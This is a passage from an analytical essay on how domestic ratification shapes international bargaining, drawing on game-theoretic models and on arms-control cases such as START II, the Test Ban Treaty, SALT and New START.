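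If that is right, governments should want their counterparts to be popular at home. Putnam expects negotiators to build up one another's standing, and he thinks America's partners have reason to worry whenever a president is weak. Diplomats refuse to negotiate with counterparts of lower rank, and Putnam considers this rational. A country might haggle best by sending a clerk who has no power to concede anything, he observes, but a senior figure can do more to get a deal accepted at home. Robert Strauss, who led the American side in the Tokyo Round of trade talks in the 1970s, had this kind of credibility. He said he spent as much time negotiating with industry, labour and Congress as with foreign governments.

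Congress has sometimes tried to reassure foreign governments. After it refused to abolish the American Selling Price, few people in Washington expected other countries to negotiate under the same procedure, so the Trade Act of 1974 guaranteed a yes-or-no vote on the next agreement.

### What doubt does to the price

Suppose A and B are again dividing 100 points. A's legislature will never accept less than 50 for A, and it might reject even a better deal if an election or scandal turns it against A's leader before the vote. B can wait for A's next leader, and expects waiting to be worth 30 points. If B signs now and the legislature refuses, B ends up 20 points worse off, because its own hawks will attack it for making concessions and getting nothing in return.

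If *q* is the chance of ratification and *s* is B's share, signing is worth *qs* − 20(1 − *q*) to B on average. B signs only if this is at least 30, so its share must be at least (50 − 20*q*)/*q*.

| Chance of ratification | Least B will accept | Most A can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 36 | 64 |
| 0.75 | 47 | 53 |
| 0.6 | 63 | 37 (too little for A's legislature) |

A's leader is sincere in every row, but doubt about ratification reduces what A can keep from 70 points to 53. Once the chance of ratification falls below about 0.71, no deal is possible. The table makes A's position look better than it is, because it treats that chance as fixed. In practice, every extra point that A concedes to B to make up for the risk would give the leader's opponents another reason to vote no.

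In the earlier take-it-or-leave-it example, B could remove the risk of refusal by offering 60 points, which sometimes helped A. Here B doubts whether the legislature will approve anything the leader brings home, and no offer removes that risk. A strict but predictable legislature may therefore improve a leader's terms, while an unpredictable one makes them worse.

Foreign governments sometimes act first for a leader whose ratifiers are in doubt. Carter's ability to deliver on energy was a major issue before the 1978 Bonn summit, but according to Putnam, West Germany and Japan enacted their parts of the bargain more than six months before Carter decided to lift oil price controls. The agreement did not protect them if he failed. But Chancellor Schmidt privately wanted the spending increase he had promised, so he would have lost little if Carter had let him down. A government that destroys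 missiles in return for a promise risks much more.

### Leaders who misjudge their own ratifiers

Iida's 1996 model of involuntary defection covers cases where leaders are unsure what their own ratifiers will accept. As Humphreys describes it, two countries divide a dollar, and each ratifier has a minimum share that their country must receive. Under majority rule, the outcome depends on the ratifier whose minimum is in the middle.

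If nine ratifiers have minimums of 42, 44, 46 and so on up to 58 points, a deal that gets their side 51 points passes by five votes to four. But if the fifth ratifier really needs 54 points rather than the 50 the leader assumed, the same deal fails by four votes to five, even though the leader was right about the other eight.

Iida found that the obvious remedy, asking the ratifiers first, can make things worse. If ratifiers know that the leader is polling them before the talks, or that the talks can reopen after a refusal, some may hold out for a better deal. Iida examined only a limited version of this behaviour. Humphreys notes that in Iida's example only one ratifier votes strategically, and only in one round.

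Kibris (2010), in *Uncertainty and Ratification Failure*, also allows the ratifier to misstate what it wants. In her model, a leader negotiates with a foreign government and needs the votes of a group in parliament, but does not know the group's preferences. The group can tell the leader what it would accept, and the foreign government hears this too. Under certain assumptions, the group always has a reason to exaggerate, so the leader learns nothing from what it says. Kibris concludes that talking beforehand then does not reduce the risk that ratification fails, though she does not claim that it must fail.

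Kibris also asks what kind of leader a hawkish legislature should want. When everyone knows what the legislature will ratify, a leader who dislikes risk is a poor choice, because a foreign government can extract more from her. When the leader has to guess, fear of rejection makes her a better choice for a legislature that is more hawkish than she is. The more hawkish the legislature, the more cautious it wants her to be.

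On 1 March 2003, Turkey's parliament rejected an agreement to let 62,000 American troops open a northern front against Iraq. More deputies voted for the agreement than against it, but abstentions left it short of a majority of those present. Turkish ports had already prepared for the deployment, and American ships were waiting off the coast. The Bush administration had to change its war plans at the last minute. Kibris cites the memoirs of the chief Turkish negotiator, who thought an earlier vote to let the Americans modernise ports and airfields had misled both governments.

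### Evidence from eleven case studies

Putnam's article prompted a large project to test the two-level game against history. Evans, Jacobson and Putnam's *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993) contains eleven studies on subjects including nuclear weapons, trade, human rights and International Monetary Fund loans. Peter Evans, a sociologist, drew the results together in the final chapter.

Evans concluded that leaders seldom tried to tie their own hands and that the tactic seldom worked when they did. This finding counts against Schelling's argument as a description of what leaders usually do. They seem to have valued their freedom to manoeuvre more than the leverage they might have gained by giving it up. The finding counts less against the idea that inherited constraints help, such as the Senate's two-thirds rule, which Carter did not choose.

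The political scientist Dan Reiter has since reached a similar conclusion about threats of war, arguing that states do not tie their hands to make a commitment to fight more credible. In one of his examples, the United States withdrew its military advisers from Ukraine just before the Russian invasion of 2022. Keeping them there would have made it harder for the United States to stay out of the war. But a commitment to fight carries dangers that a tough position in treaty talks does not, so his evidence bears only indirectly on ratification.

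In the passage that Kibris quotes, Evans reports that leaders were often wrong about what they could get ratified at home. He found no evidence that they judged their own side much more accurately than the other side. The project's researchers had expected leaders to understand their own politics well and other countries' politics badly.

This supports Iida's account of how ratification fails, and it suggests that bluffing about a legislature is harder than Schelling's critics sometimes suppose, because the leader may have no secret knowledge to exploit. It also weakens one part of the credibility argument. If foreign officials can read a legislature about as well as its own leader can, they need not discount every promise heavily, because they can make their own estimate, as Schmidt did after Senator Byrd's visit.

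Evans and colleagues did not choose their cases at random, so their studies cannot show how often ratification fails in general. But the cases do include clear failures, such as the oil agreement that American and British officials signed in August 1944. American oil producers feared that it would let Washington control their output, and President Roosevelt withdrew it from the Senate. The two governments signed a weaker version in 1945 to meet the industry's objections, but the Senate never approved that one either.

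### START II: seven years to reach a vote in Moscow

George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed the START II treaty in Moscow on 3 January 1993, less than three weeks before Bush left office. It would have cut each country to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed long-range warheads by 2003 and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. Those missiles were the core of Russia's nuclear force, and they included the heavy missiles that American negotiators had been trying to reduce since before Vladivostok. In return, Bush accepted a limit of 1,750 warheads on submarines, about half the number the United States had planned.

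On paper this was an excellent result for Washington, and Yeltsin's freedom of action helped produce it. He had settled the outline with Bush in June 1992, when no strong legislature or military command was limiting his concessions. Schelling would expect such a leader to concede a lot. Yeltsin ran into difficulty later, when he needed other Russians to accept what he had signed.

In the autumn of 1993, Yeltsin dissolved the parliament and sent tanks against the deputies who resisted. That December, nationalists and Communists did well in elections to the Duma, the new lower house. The Russian and US governments wanted START I to take effect before they ratified START II, and that did not happen until December 1994. Yeltsin sent START II to the Duma in June 1995. Six months later, the Communists became the Duma's largest party. The US Senate, after delays of its own, approved the treaty by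 87 votes to 4 in January 1996.

Yeltsin was then deeply unpopular. He won re-election in the summer of 1996 but soon needed heart surgery, and in August 1998 Russia defaulted on part of its debt. A president with more authority might have pushed the treaty through in 1996 or 1997, though Russian deputies also had reasons to oppose it that were unrelated to Yeltsin.

Cost was the most practical of these. To keep as many warheads as the treaty allowed, Russia would have had to replace its banned missiles with hundreds of new single-warhead missiles. It deployed only ten of its new Topol-M missiles in 1998 and ten more in 1999. The United States could meet many of its limits by moving warheads from existing missiles into storage, and could later put them back.

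Deputies also linked the treaty to what the United States and its allies were doing elsewhere. NATO invited Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic to join in 1997, despite Russian objections. The Duma was close to debating START II in December 1998, but put the debate off when American and British aircraft bombed Iraq. It was preparing for the debate again in March 1999 when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo. Meanwhile, support for a national missile defence was growing in Washington. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 prohibited such a system, and Russian officials regarded that treaty as the condition for any deep cut in their own missiles.

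The Duma's resistance won Russia better terms, as the Schelling conjecture predicts. At Helsinki in March 1997, President Clinton agreed to move the deadline for the cuts from 2003 to the end of 2007, which would spread out the cost. He and Yeltsin also agreed to aim for 2,000 to 2,500 warheads in a third treaty, so that Russia would not have to build missiles only to reach the START II limit. That September the two governments signed a protocol with the new deadline, along with agreements on which missile defences the ABM Treaty allowed.

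The better terms created a new problem, because the Senate now had to approve the 1997 protocol. Many Republican senators wanted to end the ABM Treaty and did not want to vote for agreements that would reaffirm it. Clinton never submitted them to the Senate.

Vladimir Putin became acting president on the last day of 1999, shortly after elections produced a friendlier Duma. On 14 April 2000 the Duma approved START II by 288 votes to 131, well above the 226 it needed. By then NATO had expanded and fought its war over Kosovo, so these grievances could delay approval but did not make it impossible. The change of president and deputies probably mattered a great deal.

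Having no agreement also looked worse to Russian ratifiers in 2000 than it had in 1995, which would have helped any president. Russia's old missiles were wearing out, and its military leaders could see that the force would shrink with or without a treaty. Rejection would have left the United States free to keep far more warheads than Russia could afford.

Even Putin won approval for START II only with conditions. Russia would not exchange the final documents until the United States had ratified the 1997 missile-defence agreements, and it reserved the right to withdraw if Washington left the ABM Treaty. Clinton did not have the 67 Senate votes he needed to ratify those agreements. George W. Bush took the United States out of the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and the next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

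A stronger Yeltsin could probably have brought the treaty into force in 1996, before either side had added anything to it. It probably would not have survived the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, but Russia might have dismantled many of its heavy missiles by then. By 2000, a strong leader in Moscow was no longer enough to bring the treaty into force. Yeltsin's weakness explains the years of delay better than it explains the final collapse, which required resistance in both Moscow and Washington.

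The delay also hurt the United States. Starting in 1997, Congress barred the Pentagon from cutting its forces below the limits of the first START treaty until START II took effect. Congress wanted to keep pressure on Russia, but the ban kept the United States paying for missiles and submarines that the Pentagon had planned to retire. In May 2002 Bush and Putin signed a shorter treaty, which limited deployed warheads but did not ban land-based missiles that carry more than one. Russia kept its heavy missiles and later built new missiles with multiple warheads.

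### The Senate votes down the test ban

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. Clinton was the first leader to sign it, in September 1996, and he sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Committee on Foreign Relations, refused to hold hearings on it until Clinton submitted the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the 1997 missile-defence agreements, which Helms expected to defeat.

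In September 1999, Democratic senators threatened to hold up other business unless the Senate took up the treaty. Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, surprised them at the end of the month by offering a vote within about two weeks. Republican opponents of the treaty had been quietly counting votes and already had more than the 34 needed to defeat it. The Democrats accepted a timetable that allowed only 14 hours of debate.

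During the hurried committee hearings that followed, the administration realised that it would lose. It tried to postpone the vote and failed, which is why Kibris includes the treaty among her examples of ratification failure. Sixty-two senators, 24 of them Republicans, signed a letter asking for a delay, but the Senate could change the timetable only by unanimous consent. A few Republicans objected because they wanted an assurance that the treaty would not return while Clinton was president. On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 48 votes to 51. Approval required at least 18 more votes.

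Clinton's relations with the Senate were poor. The House had impeached him in December 1998 for perjury and obstruction of justice, and the Senate had acquitted him in February. Many Republicans distrusted him and did not want to give him a diplomatic success. It is hard to judge how much this affected the vote. Three of the four Republicans who supported the treaty had voted to acquit him on both charges, but so had Susan Collins and Olympia Snowe, who opposed the treaty.

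The treaty probably suffered more from the lack of an endorser, a well-informed legislator whose support colleagues take as a sign that a deal is safe. Richard Lugar, a Republican who had worked for earlier arms treaties, said he would vote no. He complained about the rushed timetable, but he also doubted that inspectors could detect very small tests or that the United States could maintain its weapons without testing them. Six former secretaries of defence wrote to oppose the treaty. Serving and former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it, but Republican senators looking to their own party for guidance found few prominent colleagues in favour.

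In April 1997, Clinton had won approval for the Chemical Weapons Convention from a Senate with the same number of Republicans as the one that later voted on the test ban. Twenty-nine of them voted yes. His officials had spent months negotiating conditions with Helms. Lugar supported the convention, as did Bob Dole, whom Clinton had defeated in the presidential election the year before, and Lott voted for it. The administration made no comparable effort for the test ban before it accepted a date for the vote.

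The two treaties also differed in substance. The United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons but intended to keep its nuclear arsenal indefinitely. A stronger president could probably have obtained the postponement, since a majority of senators wanted one. Winning 67 votes in October 1999 would have been much harder, because it required all 45 Democrats and 22 Republicans. Even a popular president could hardly have found 18 more Republicans in two weeks. A year of preparation and a few respected endorsers might have put approval within reach, though the doubts about maintaining the weapons would have remained.

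The United States did not resume testing after the rejection. Its last nuclear test had been in September 1992, and successive presidents kept to a voluntary halt. For opponents of the treaty, the lack of an agreement proved quite acceptable, because other governments also refrained from testing, except North Korea, which began in 2006. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to seek the Senate's approval but never asked for a second vote. In 2018 the Trump administration announced that it would not seek ratification.

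The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, including the United States, Russia and China. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the American position. China signed on the same day as the United States and has not ratified either, and its leaders can cite the Senate's vote against the treaty as a reason.

On 30 October 2025, shortly before he met Xi Jinping in South Korea, Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026 a senior State Department official accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear explosion in June 2020, which China denied. The test-ban treaty allows on-site inspections to settle such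 accusations, but no government can request one until the treaty is in force.

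## The case that approval can be bought at a price

Clinton won Senate approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention after months of bargaining with Jesse Helms, which fits the view that a leader can usually win approval through side payments if he is willing to concede enough. Scholars who hold this view also think that doves have to concede more than hawks.

### Why it took Nixon to go to China

Richard Nixon had made his name as an opponent of communism, and his visit to Beijing in February 1972 was a success at home. Commentators concluded that only a hawk could have done it. Cukierman and Tommasi (1998), in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, turned this saying into a formal argument. Voters know less about the world than their government does, and they are unsure how much its leanings colour what it tells them. If a dove proposes peace with an adversary, they can't tell whether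 the moment is right or whether the dove would have proposed it anyway. A hawk has no such leaning, so voters infer that he has good reasons. Under some conditions, a government therefore gains more support the less typical the policy is of that government. Cukierman and Tommasi also mention Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister who made peace with Egypt.

Mattes and Weeks (2018) tested this in an experiment. In April and May 2017 they surveyed a representative sample of 1,200 US citizens about an imaginary President Richards, in office in 2027. They decided at random whether each respondent read that Richards was a hawk or a dove, and a Democrat or a Republican. Every respondent then read that relations with China were very tense and that the Arctic was a likely flashpoint. Half learned that Richards had withdrawn troops from the Arctic and cancelled exercises there, and the other half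 that he had changed nothing.

Compared with doing nothing, ordering the withdrawal raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dove and 12 for a hawk, a 23-point advantage for the hawk. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China exploited the gesture, they punished both presidents, but the dove more. If China responded with friendship, they rewarded the hawk but still penalized the dove. Respondents were more confident that a hawk's gesture served the national interest, and they saw a hawk who made one as a moderate. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Mattes and Weeks report a series of such experiments and again find that hawks are better placed at home to begin a reconciliation.

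The researchers told those respondents about the president's reputation and his policy, but real voters often notice neither. In December 2010, just before the Senate voted on the New START treaty with Russia, a Pew survey found that 52 percent of Americans had heard only a little about it and 31 percent had heard nothing. The experiment also concerned a unilateral withdrawal, which voters may judge more harshly than a treaty that binds both sides. The experiment is better evidence of how people reason about hawks and doves than of how a ratification vote will go.

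A hawk must also want an agreement. Schultz (2005), in *The Politics of Risking Peace*, models two distrustful countries, one of which holds an election between two rounds of dealings. In the model, when trust is low but conflict is damaging, the leader most likely to begin cooperating is a moderate from the more hawkish party. Doves are better at getting the other country to cooperate in the short run, but cooperation is more likely to last if a hawk began it. One plausible reason is that a dovish opposition has little wish to undo a hawk's agreement.

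In 1972 Nixon was moderate enough not to challenge Beijing's position that Taiwan was part of China. In *No, Trump can't count on a hawk's advantage in making peace*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) doubted that President Trump could make comparable concessions to North Korea. Trump met Kim Jong Un in Singapore in June 2018 and in Hanoi in February 2019, and the Hanoi meeting ended without an agreement.

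A hawk may also get better terms abroad. *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections* (Melnick and Smith 2022) gives a numerical example in which a foreign government can ask a leader to concede either one third or two thirds of what is in dispute. A leader's net benefit is the value of having an agreement, which is 1/2 for a dove and 1/4 for a hawk, minus the square of the concession. For a concession of two thirds, that square is 4/9, so the dove narrowly accepts and the hawk refuses. With no further election ahead, the foreign government therefore gets two thirds from the dove and one third from the hawk.

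Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, points out that Mikhail Gorbachev, who did at least as much as Reagan to end the Cold War, was a dove. So was Anwar Sadat, who made peace with Begin for Egypt. Neither faced competitive elections. Goldfien argues that a hawk's credibility is valuable only when the people who hold a leader to account know less than the leader does. The senior officials who constrain some autocrats are usually well informed about foreign affairs, so a hawk has no special power to reassure them. A legislature contains both kinds of people, a few experts and a majority of non-experts.

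### Why senators doubt a dove

*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) starts from the fact that doves do get arms treaties ratified. It suggests that Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat whom Nixon defeated in 1968, could also have gone to China, but would have had to make more side payments. The paper uses "ratification premium" to mean the additional side payments that a dovish president must make to get an agreement approved.

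In their model, each politician weighs military strength against everything else a country could buy. Let *m* be the share of national resources that the United States spends on arms, and *f* the share that its adversary spends. A politician's satisfaction is

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *f*).

The first part is what remains for civilian use. The second is the country's share of whatever the two rivals are competing for, such as influence or territory. This share grows as the country outspends its adversary. The number *g* measures how much the politician cares about that competition, so a hawk has a high *g* and a dove a low one.

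Suppose both countries spend 25 percent, and a treaty would reduce both to 15 percent. If the adversary cheats, it stays at 25. The formula gives these results for three politicians:

| | No treaty | Treaty, adversary complies | Treaty, adversary cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove (*g* = 0.64) | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| Pivotal senator (*g* = 1) | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.23 |
| Hawk (*g* = 1.44) | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.39 |

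The senator, the hawk and the dove all gain if the adversary complies. If it cheats, the senator and the hawk would rather have had no treaty, but the dove is still better off with one. With the adversary at 25 percent, the dove would have chosen to spend 15 percent anyway, and the treaty gives him political cover for doing so.

The president has better intelligence than most senators about whether the adversary will comply. A hawkish president would sign this treaty only if he expected compliance, so the pivotal senator can infer from his signature that the treaty is safe. She learns nothing about compliance from a dove's signature, because he would like to spend less on arms whatever the other side does and would sign in either case. She can therefore doubt the treaty without thinking him dishonest or foolish.

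A president can also be too hawkish for any of this to matter, because he will refuse even the smallest cut the other government demands. Presidents between the extremes want cuts only if the adversary makes them too, and they can get a treaty ratified without anyone's help.

### What an endorser has to sell

An endorser can settle the pivotal senator's doubts. Kreps and colleagues assume that he knows as much as the president about the adversary and would never support cuts if he expected cheating. If he is no more hawkish than the senator, he backs every safe treaty that she would accept, and she votes with him. The president then wins her vote without giving anything in return.

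But members of the armed services committees tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues. Suppose the pivotal senator would accept a cut of 16 units if she knew it was safe, while the endorser would accept no more than 10. A dovish president proposes 16, and the endorser does not support it. The senator can't tell whether the endorser thinks the cut is unsafe or just deeper than he likes. If she always voted yes, a dovish president could get the same treaty approved even when the adversary was about to cheat, so she must reject it some of the time. The president can avoid this risk by proposing a cut of only 10.

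He can also win the endorser's support by adding 6 units of arms that the treaty does not cover. If the treaty limits missiles, for example, he might build more bombers. The net cut is then 10, which the endorser can accept.

Even when senators know that the president won an endorsement by making a concession, they can learn something from the concession's size. An endorser who expected the adversary to cheat would accept no net cut at all, so the president would have to add back at least 16. If the endorser settles for 6, a senator can infer that he thinks the treaty is safe. She can infer this only if she can see the concession, and she should be suspicious of an endorser who needed a very large one.

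Paying the pivotal senator directly would cost more than paying the endorser. She does not know whether the treaty is safe, so the president would have to offer her more than any president with an unsafe treaty would be willing to pay. The endorser already knows whether it is safe, so the president need only offer him enough to make supporting a safe treaty worthwhile.

Side payments for arms treaties usually take the form of defence spending. An endorser has to argue that a treaty leaves the country secure, and more submarines might help him do that. Public works, which Carter offered for votes on the Panama Canal, would be less useful because a new dam in the endorser's state would not support his argument.

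Winning approval this way therefore works out badly for people who want disarmament. In the example, a moderate president whom senators trusted could have secured the full cut of 16, while the dove secures only 10. He may still keep his reputation as a dove, because voters notice the treaty more than the weapons programme that accompanied it. He may instead decide that the concession is too large and risk a vote without it.

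Partisanship raises the required payment just as hawkishness does. If the endorser belongs to the other party and would enjoy seeing the president fail, he might accept a net cut of only 7, which raises the payment from 6 to 9. Kreps and colleagues show that an observer cannot tell him from a more hawkish senator without partisan motives, because the two behave identically. As the parties move further apart, Democratic presidents have to make larger payments and have more reason to seek a form of agreement that avoids the Senate.

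### SALT I and the Jackson amendment

Kreps and colleagues test the model on two pairs of agreements, each with one Republican and one Democratic president.

| Agreement | President who signed | Signed | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I: ABM Treaty | Nixon | May 1972 | 88–2, August 1972 |
| SALT I: Interim Agreement | Nixon | May 1972 | 88–2, September 1972 |
| SALT II | Carter | June 1979 | None |
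| Moscow Treaty | George W. Bush | May 2002 | 95–0, March 2003 |
| New START | Obama | April 2010 | 71–26, December 2010 |

Nixon faced a Democratic Senate majority that was already fighting him over Vietnam, but by January 1972 his officials expected no more than 20 senators to oppose a SALT agreement. When the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff made late demands for new weapons, the administration agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber as side payments. Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, later wrote, however, in his memoir that the administration had been "determined to do anyway" what the chiefs wanted. His account might be self-serving, but Nixon had asked for more Trident money before he signed the agreements.

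The Interim Agreement was the harder problem. It froze missile launchers for five years, with about 1,600 on land for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States. Nixon dealt with this problem by supporting an amendment from Senator Henry Jackson, a Washington State Democrat who spoke for hawks in both parties. The Senate adopted the amendment 56 to 35, and Jackson settled for a promise that a later agreement would correct this one.

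Nixon gave up almost nothing with the amendment, because it applied only to future negotiations. Ford had to satisfy it at Vladivostok. A president can thus win an endorsement partly by limiting his successors' freedom to bargain, which is not a loss to him in the model. Nixon also replaced much of the staff of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency after the votes, partly to please hawks, though this suited his own views too.

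### Nunn's price for SALT II

Carter had promised in his inaugural address to move towards eliminating all nuclear weapons. In 1977 he cancelled the B-1 bomber, which Vance later said hurt Carter politically because critics took it as proof that he was soft on defence. Two days after the 1978 elections, Madeleine Albright, who handled relations with Congress for the National Security Council, wrote that the administration had to keep every vote it had for SALT II and win 20 of 24 undecided senators. Approval takes 67 votes, so she evidently counted about 47 as already won.

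The White House first sought Jackson's endorsement. It let his protégé, Lieutenant General Edward Rowny, represent the Joint Chiefs at the talks, but Rowny resigned just before the signing and Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Republican minority leader, had helped with the Panama Canal treaties but was planning to run for president. Carter's aides guessed that Baker would look for a way to support SALT at a "huge and well-publicized price" to the administration. He came out against the treaty on 27 June 1979.

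That left Sam Nunn, a conservative Democrat from Georgia whom colleagues trusted on military questions. Lawton Chiles of Florida told a reporter that SALT "hurts your head" and that most senators had no time to become experts, which is why they needed someone like Nunn.

Nunn objected mainly to the defence budget rather than the treaty. Carter had asked for spending to grow by 3 percent a year after inflation, and in a letter of 2 August Nunn and two colleagues asked for at least 4 to 5 percent. Carter resisted in public, since this was more than the Pentagon had requested and inflation was already high. He conceded part of the increase in October, and on 12 December he announced growth of around 4 percent. Five days later Nunn and 18 other senators wrote to complain that the United States was still losing ground militarily.

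By then events abroad were also hurting the treaty. In late August a dispute over a Soviet brigade in Cuba had become public, which delayed the Senate's work and made senators doubt American intelligence. Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in early November. The Foreign Relations Committee still approved the treaty that month, by 9 votes to 6, but in December the Armed Services Committee issued a hostile report that Jackson had drafted. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan at the end of the month, and in January Carter asked the Senate to put off the debate.

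### Overreach or events?

Kreps and colleagues conclude that Carter nearly succeeded. Dan Caldwell, a political scientist who wrote a history of the debate, thinks the Senate would have approved SALT II if it had voted in mid or late August. Woolf judges that the treaty probably lacked the votes. The committee's 9–6 vote gives her view some support, because the same proportion in the full Senate would have been 60 votes, seven short of the 67 needed. The evidence that Nunn was leaning towards voting yes is mostly second-hand, and his letter of 17 December suggests that he would have asked for more.

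The case that Carter overreached is stronger for 1977 than for 1979. He inherited a nearly complete agreement from Ford, but in March 1977 he sent Vance to Moscow with a proposal for much deeper cuts, which Brezhnev rejected. The two governments then took more than two years to reach a treaty whose final ceiling, 2,250 delivery vehicles, was only 150 below the one agreed at Vladivostok. That delay exposed the treaty to the trouble over Cuba and Iran, and then to the invasion of Afghanistan, which ended the Senate debate. Had Carter accepted Ford's draft, the Senate might have voted before these events, though the Panama Canal treaties would have competed for the same votes.

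The model also leaves out the time Carter spent bargaining with Nunn. A vote in the autumn of 1979 would have come before the invasion. Meeting Nunn's demands also risked losing the votes of McGovern, Hatfield and Proxmire, who had written to Carter in March to urge him not to build up arms that SALT did not cover. In the model, only one senator is pivotal and a concession to the endorser loses the president no other votes, so this risk is left out too.

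The United States stayed within the unratified treaty's limits until November 1986, when it put another bomber with cruise missiles into service. By then defence spending had risen sharply, so the hawks got the spending that Nunn had demanded without having to vote for the treaty.

### The Moscow Treaty and New START

Bush and Putin's Moscow Treaty limited each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed long-range warheads by the end of 2012. The two countries negotiated it in about five months. It had no inspections of its own and relied on those in START I. Senator John Kerry, a Democrat, called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered". His amendment to strengthen verification failed by 50 votes to 45. Bush offered senators no significant side payment, but every senator who voted then approved the treaty, because doves preferred a weak treaty to none and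 hawks trusted Bush.

New START lowered the limit to 1,550 warheads, but it counted each bomber as one warhead, so by some counts the Moscow Treaty had made the deeper cut. The Obama administration expected an easy vote, but several Republicans cited Obama's call for a world without nuclear weapons as a reason to doubt his bargaining. Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia at the National Security Council, told Kreps that Bush could have asked senators to trust him, but that they did not trust that Obama had got the best deal.

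Even with every Democrat's vote, Obama needed at least nine Republicans, and most of them looked to Jon Kyl of Arizona, the party's second-ranking senator. Administration officials had at least 30 exchanges with Kyl between August 2009 and November 2010. When Obama submitted the treaty in May 2010, he promised $80 billion over ten years to modernize the nuclear weapons complex, more than he would have chosen to spend. After Republicans gained seats in the November elections, he added $4.1 billion, bringing the total to about $85 billion.

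Kyl withdrew his support that month anyway. Obama kept the offer open and found another supporter in Bob Corker, a Republican senator from Tennessee. Obama also assured the Senate in writing that the treaty would not limit missile defence. General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, endorsed the treaty, as did five former Republican secretaries of state in a newspaper article. On 22 December the Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour. The New York Times observed that no American–Russian arms treaty had ever been ratified against so many opposing votes. New START expired in February 2026, but the modernization of the arsenal continues.

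### How well the cases support the theory

The two Democrats faced more resistance and offered more to overcome it, but being doves was only part of the reason. SALT II limited more kinds of weapons than SALT I, and senators debated it after several years of Soviet intervention in Africa. New START needed a new inspection system, while the Moscow Treaty could rely on one the Senate had already approved. Russia had also invaded Georgia in 2008, and the parties in Congress were further apart than when the Senate approved the Moscow Treaty in 2003. Ford's experience is further evidence that hawks don't simply have an advantage. He was a Republican, yet the Pentagon and Reagan's primary challenge kept him from finishing SALT II.

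Nunn also fits the model poorly. Kreps and colleagues place politicians on a left-right scale based on their votes in Congress, which puts Nunn slightly to the left of the pivotal senator. Under their model, an endorser in that position should not be able to win concessions in return for support. The scale probably understates how hawkish Nunn was on defence because it reflects votes on every subject, but this also makes it an uncertain guide to the other cases.

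Kennedy and Clinton both made commitments to win support for two nuclear test ban treaties outside the pairs. Kennedy, a Democrat, promised the Joint Chiefs an active programme of underground tests, and Jackson endorsed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the Senate approved by 80 votes to 19 in 1963. In 1995 Clinton committed about $4.5 billion a year to maintaining nuclear weapons without tests, which helped him win over the military and the weapons laboratories. But he had no leading Republican endorser and lost the 1999 vote on the test ban, so generous spending is not enough to secure approval.

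The theory is harder to test when a treaty fails, because it can explain a dove's failure as well as his success. One can say that he succeeded because he paid the premium, or that he failed because it had become too high, which is how Kreps and colleagues describe the effect of Afghanistan. It is easier to check whether doves pay more than hawks for similar treaties, but four cases can give that claim only modest support.

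### What the other government does about it

Kreps and colleagues assume that the foreign state makes a fixed concession and accepts any treaty that cuts American forces enough, regardless of what the president later promises the Senate. They acknowledge that this leaves out the Schelling conjecture, under which a dovish president might use a hawkish endorser to get more from the other side and so concede less at home.

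The omission could also make approval look easier to win than it is. In the earlier example, the treaty cut 16 units and the president added back 6. Suppose the foreign government wanted a real reduction of at least 12. A cut of 16 would have satisfied it, but the net cut is only 10, so it may decide that its own cuts are no longer safe. If it foresees this during the talks, it will demand limits on other weapons too. The president then has nothing left to offer the endorser, and no deal is possible, even though both governments and the pivotal senator would have accepted one.

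Moscow does not seem to have objected to the extra defence spending that Carter and Obama offered, according to Kreps and colleagues. But the Russian parliament did react to Obama's assurance on missile defence. When it approved New START in January 2011, it stated that Russia could withdraw if American defences threatened Russian forces. On 12 December 1979, the day Carter announced his larger budget and NATO agreed to deploy new American missiles in Europe, the Politburo decided to send troops into Afghanistan. By then Soviet leaders had little reason to hold back for the sake of a treaty that the Senate might never approve. It is hard to prove that this influenced their decision, but if it did, the struggle for Senate votes helped bring about the invasion, which then ended that struggle.

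### Endorsers who ask for more

A president would like to agree on terms with an endorser before signing, but Kreps and colleagues point out that no senator can credibly promise not to ask for more afterwards. Once the president has signed, failure would embarrass him abroad, and he can no longer change the text for the senator without reopening the talks. Nunn wanted more after Carter had raised planned growth in defence spending from 3 percent to about 4, and Kyl dropped out after the White House had raised its offer. Obama's money was not wasted, because it was a public commitment that also mattered to Corker, but a private favour to Kyl would have achieved nothing.

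Endorsers also have reason to be distrustful. In the model, the treaty and the side payment take effect together or not at all. But New START took effect in February 2011, while the modernization money depended on annual budgets passed by Congress. That summer the White House and Congress agreed to limit federal spending. The weapons complex then received less than the plan had set out, and Republicans accused Obama of breaking his word. A senator who remembers this may want the money approved before voting on the next treaty.

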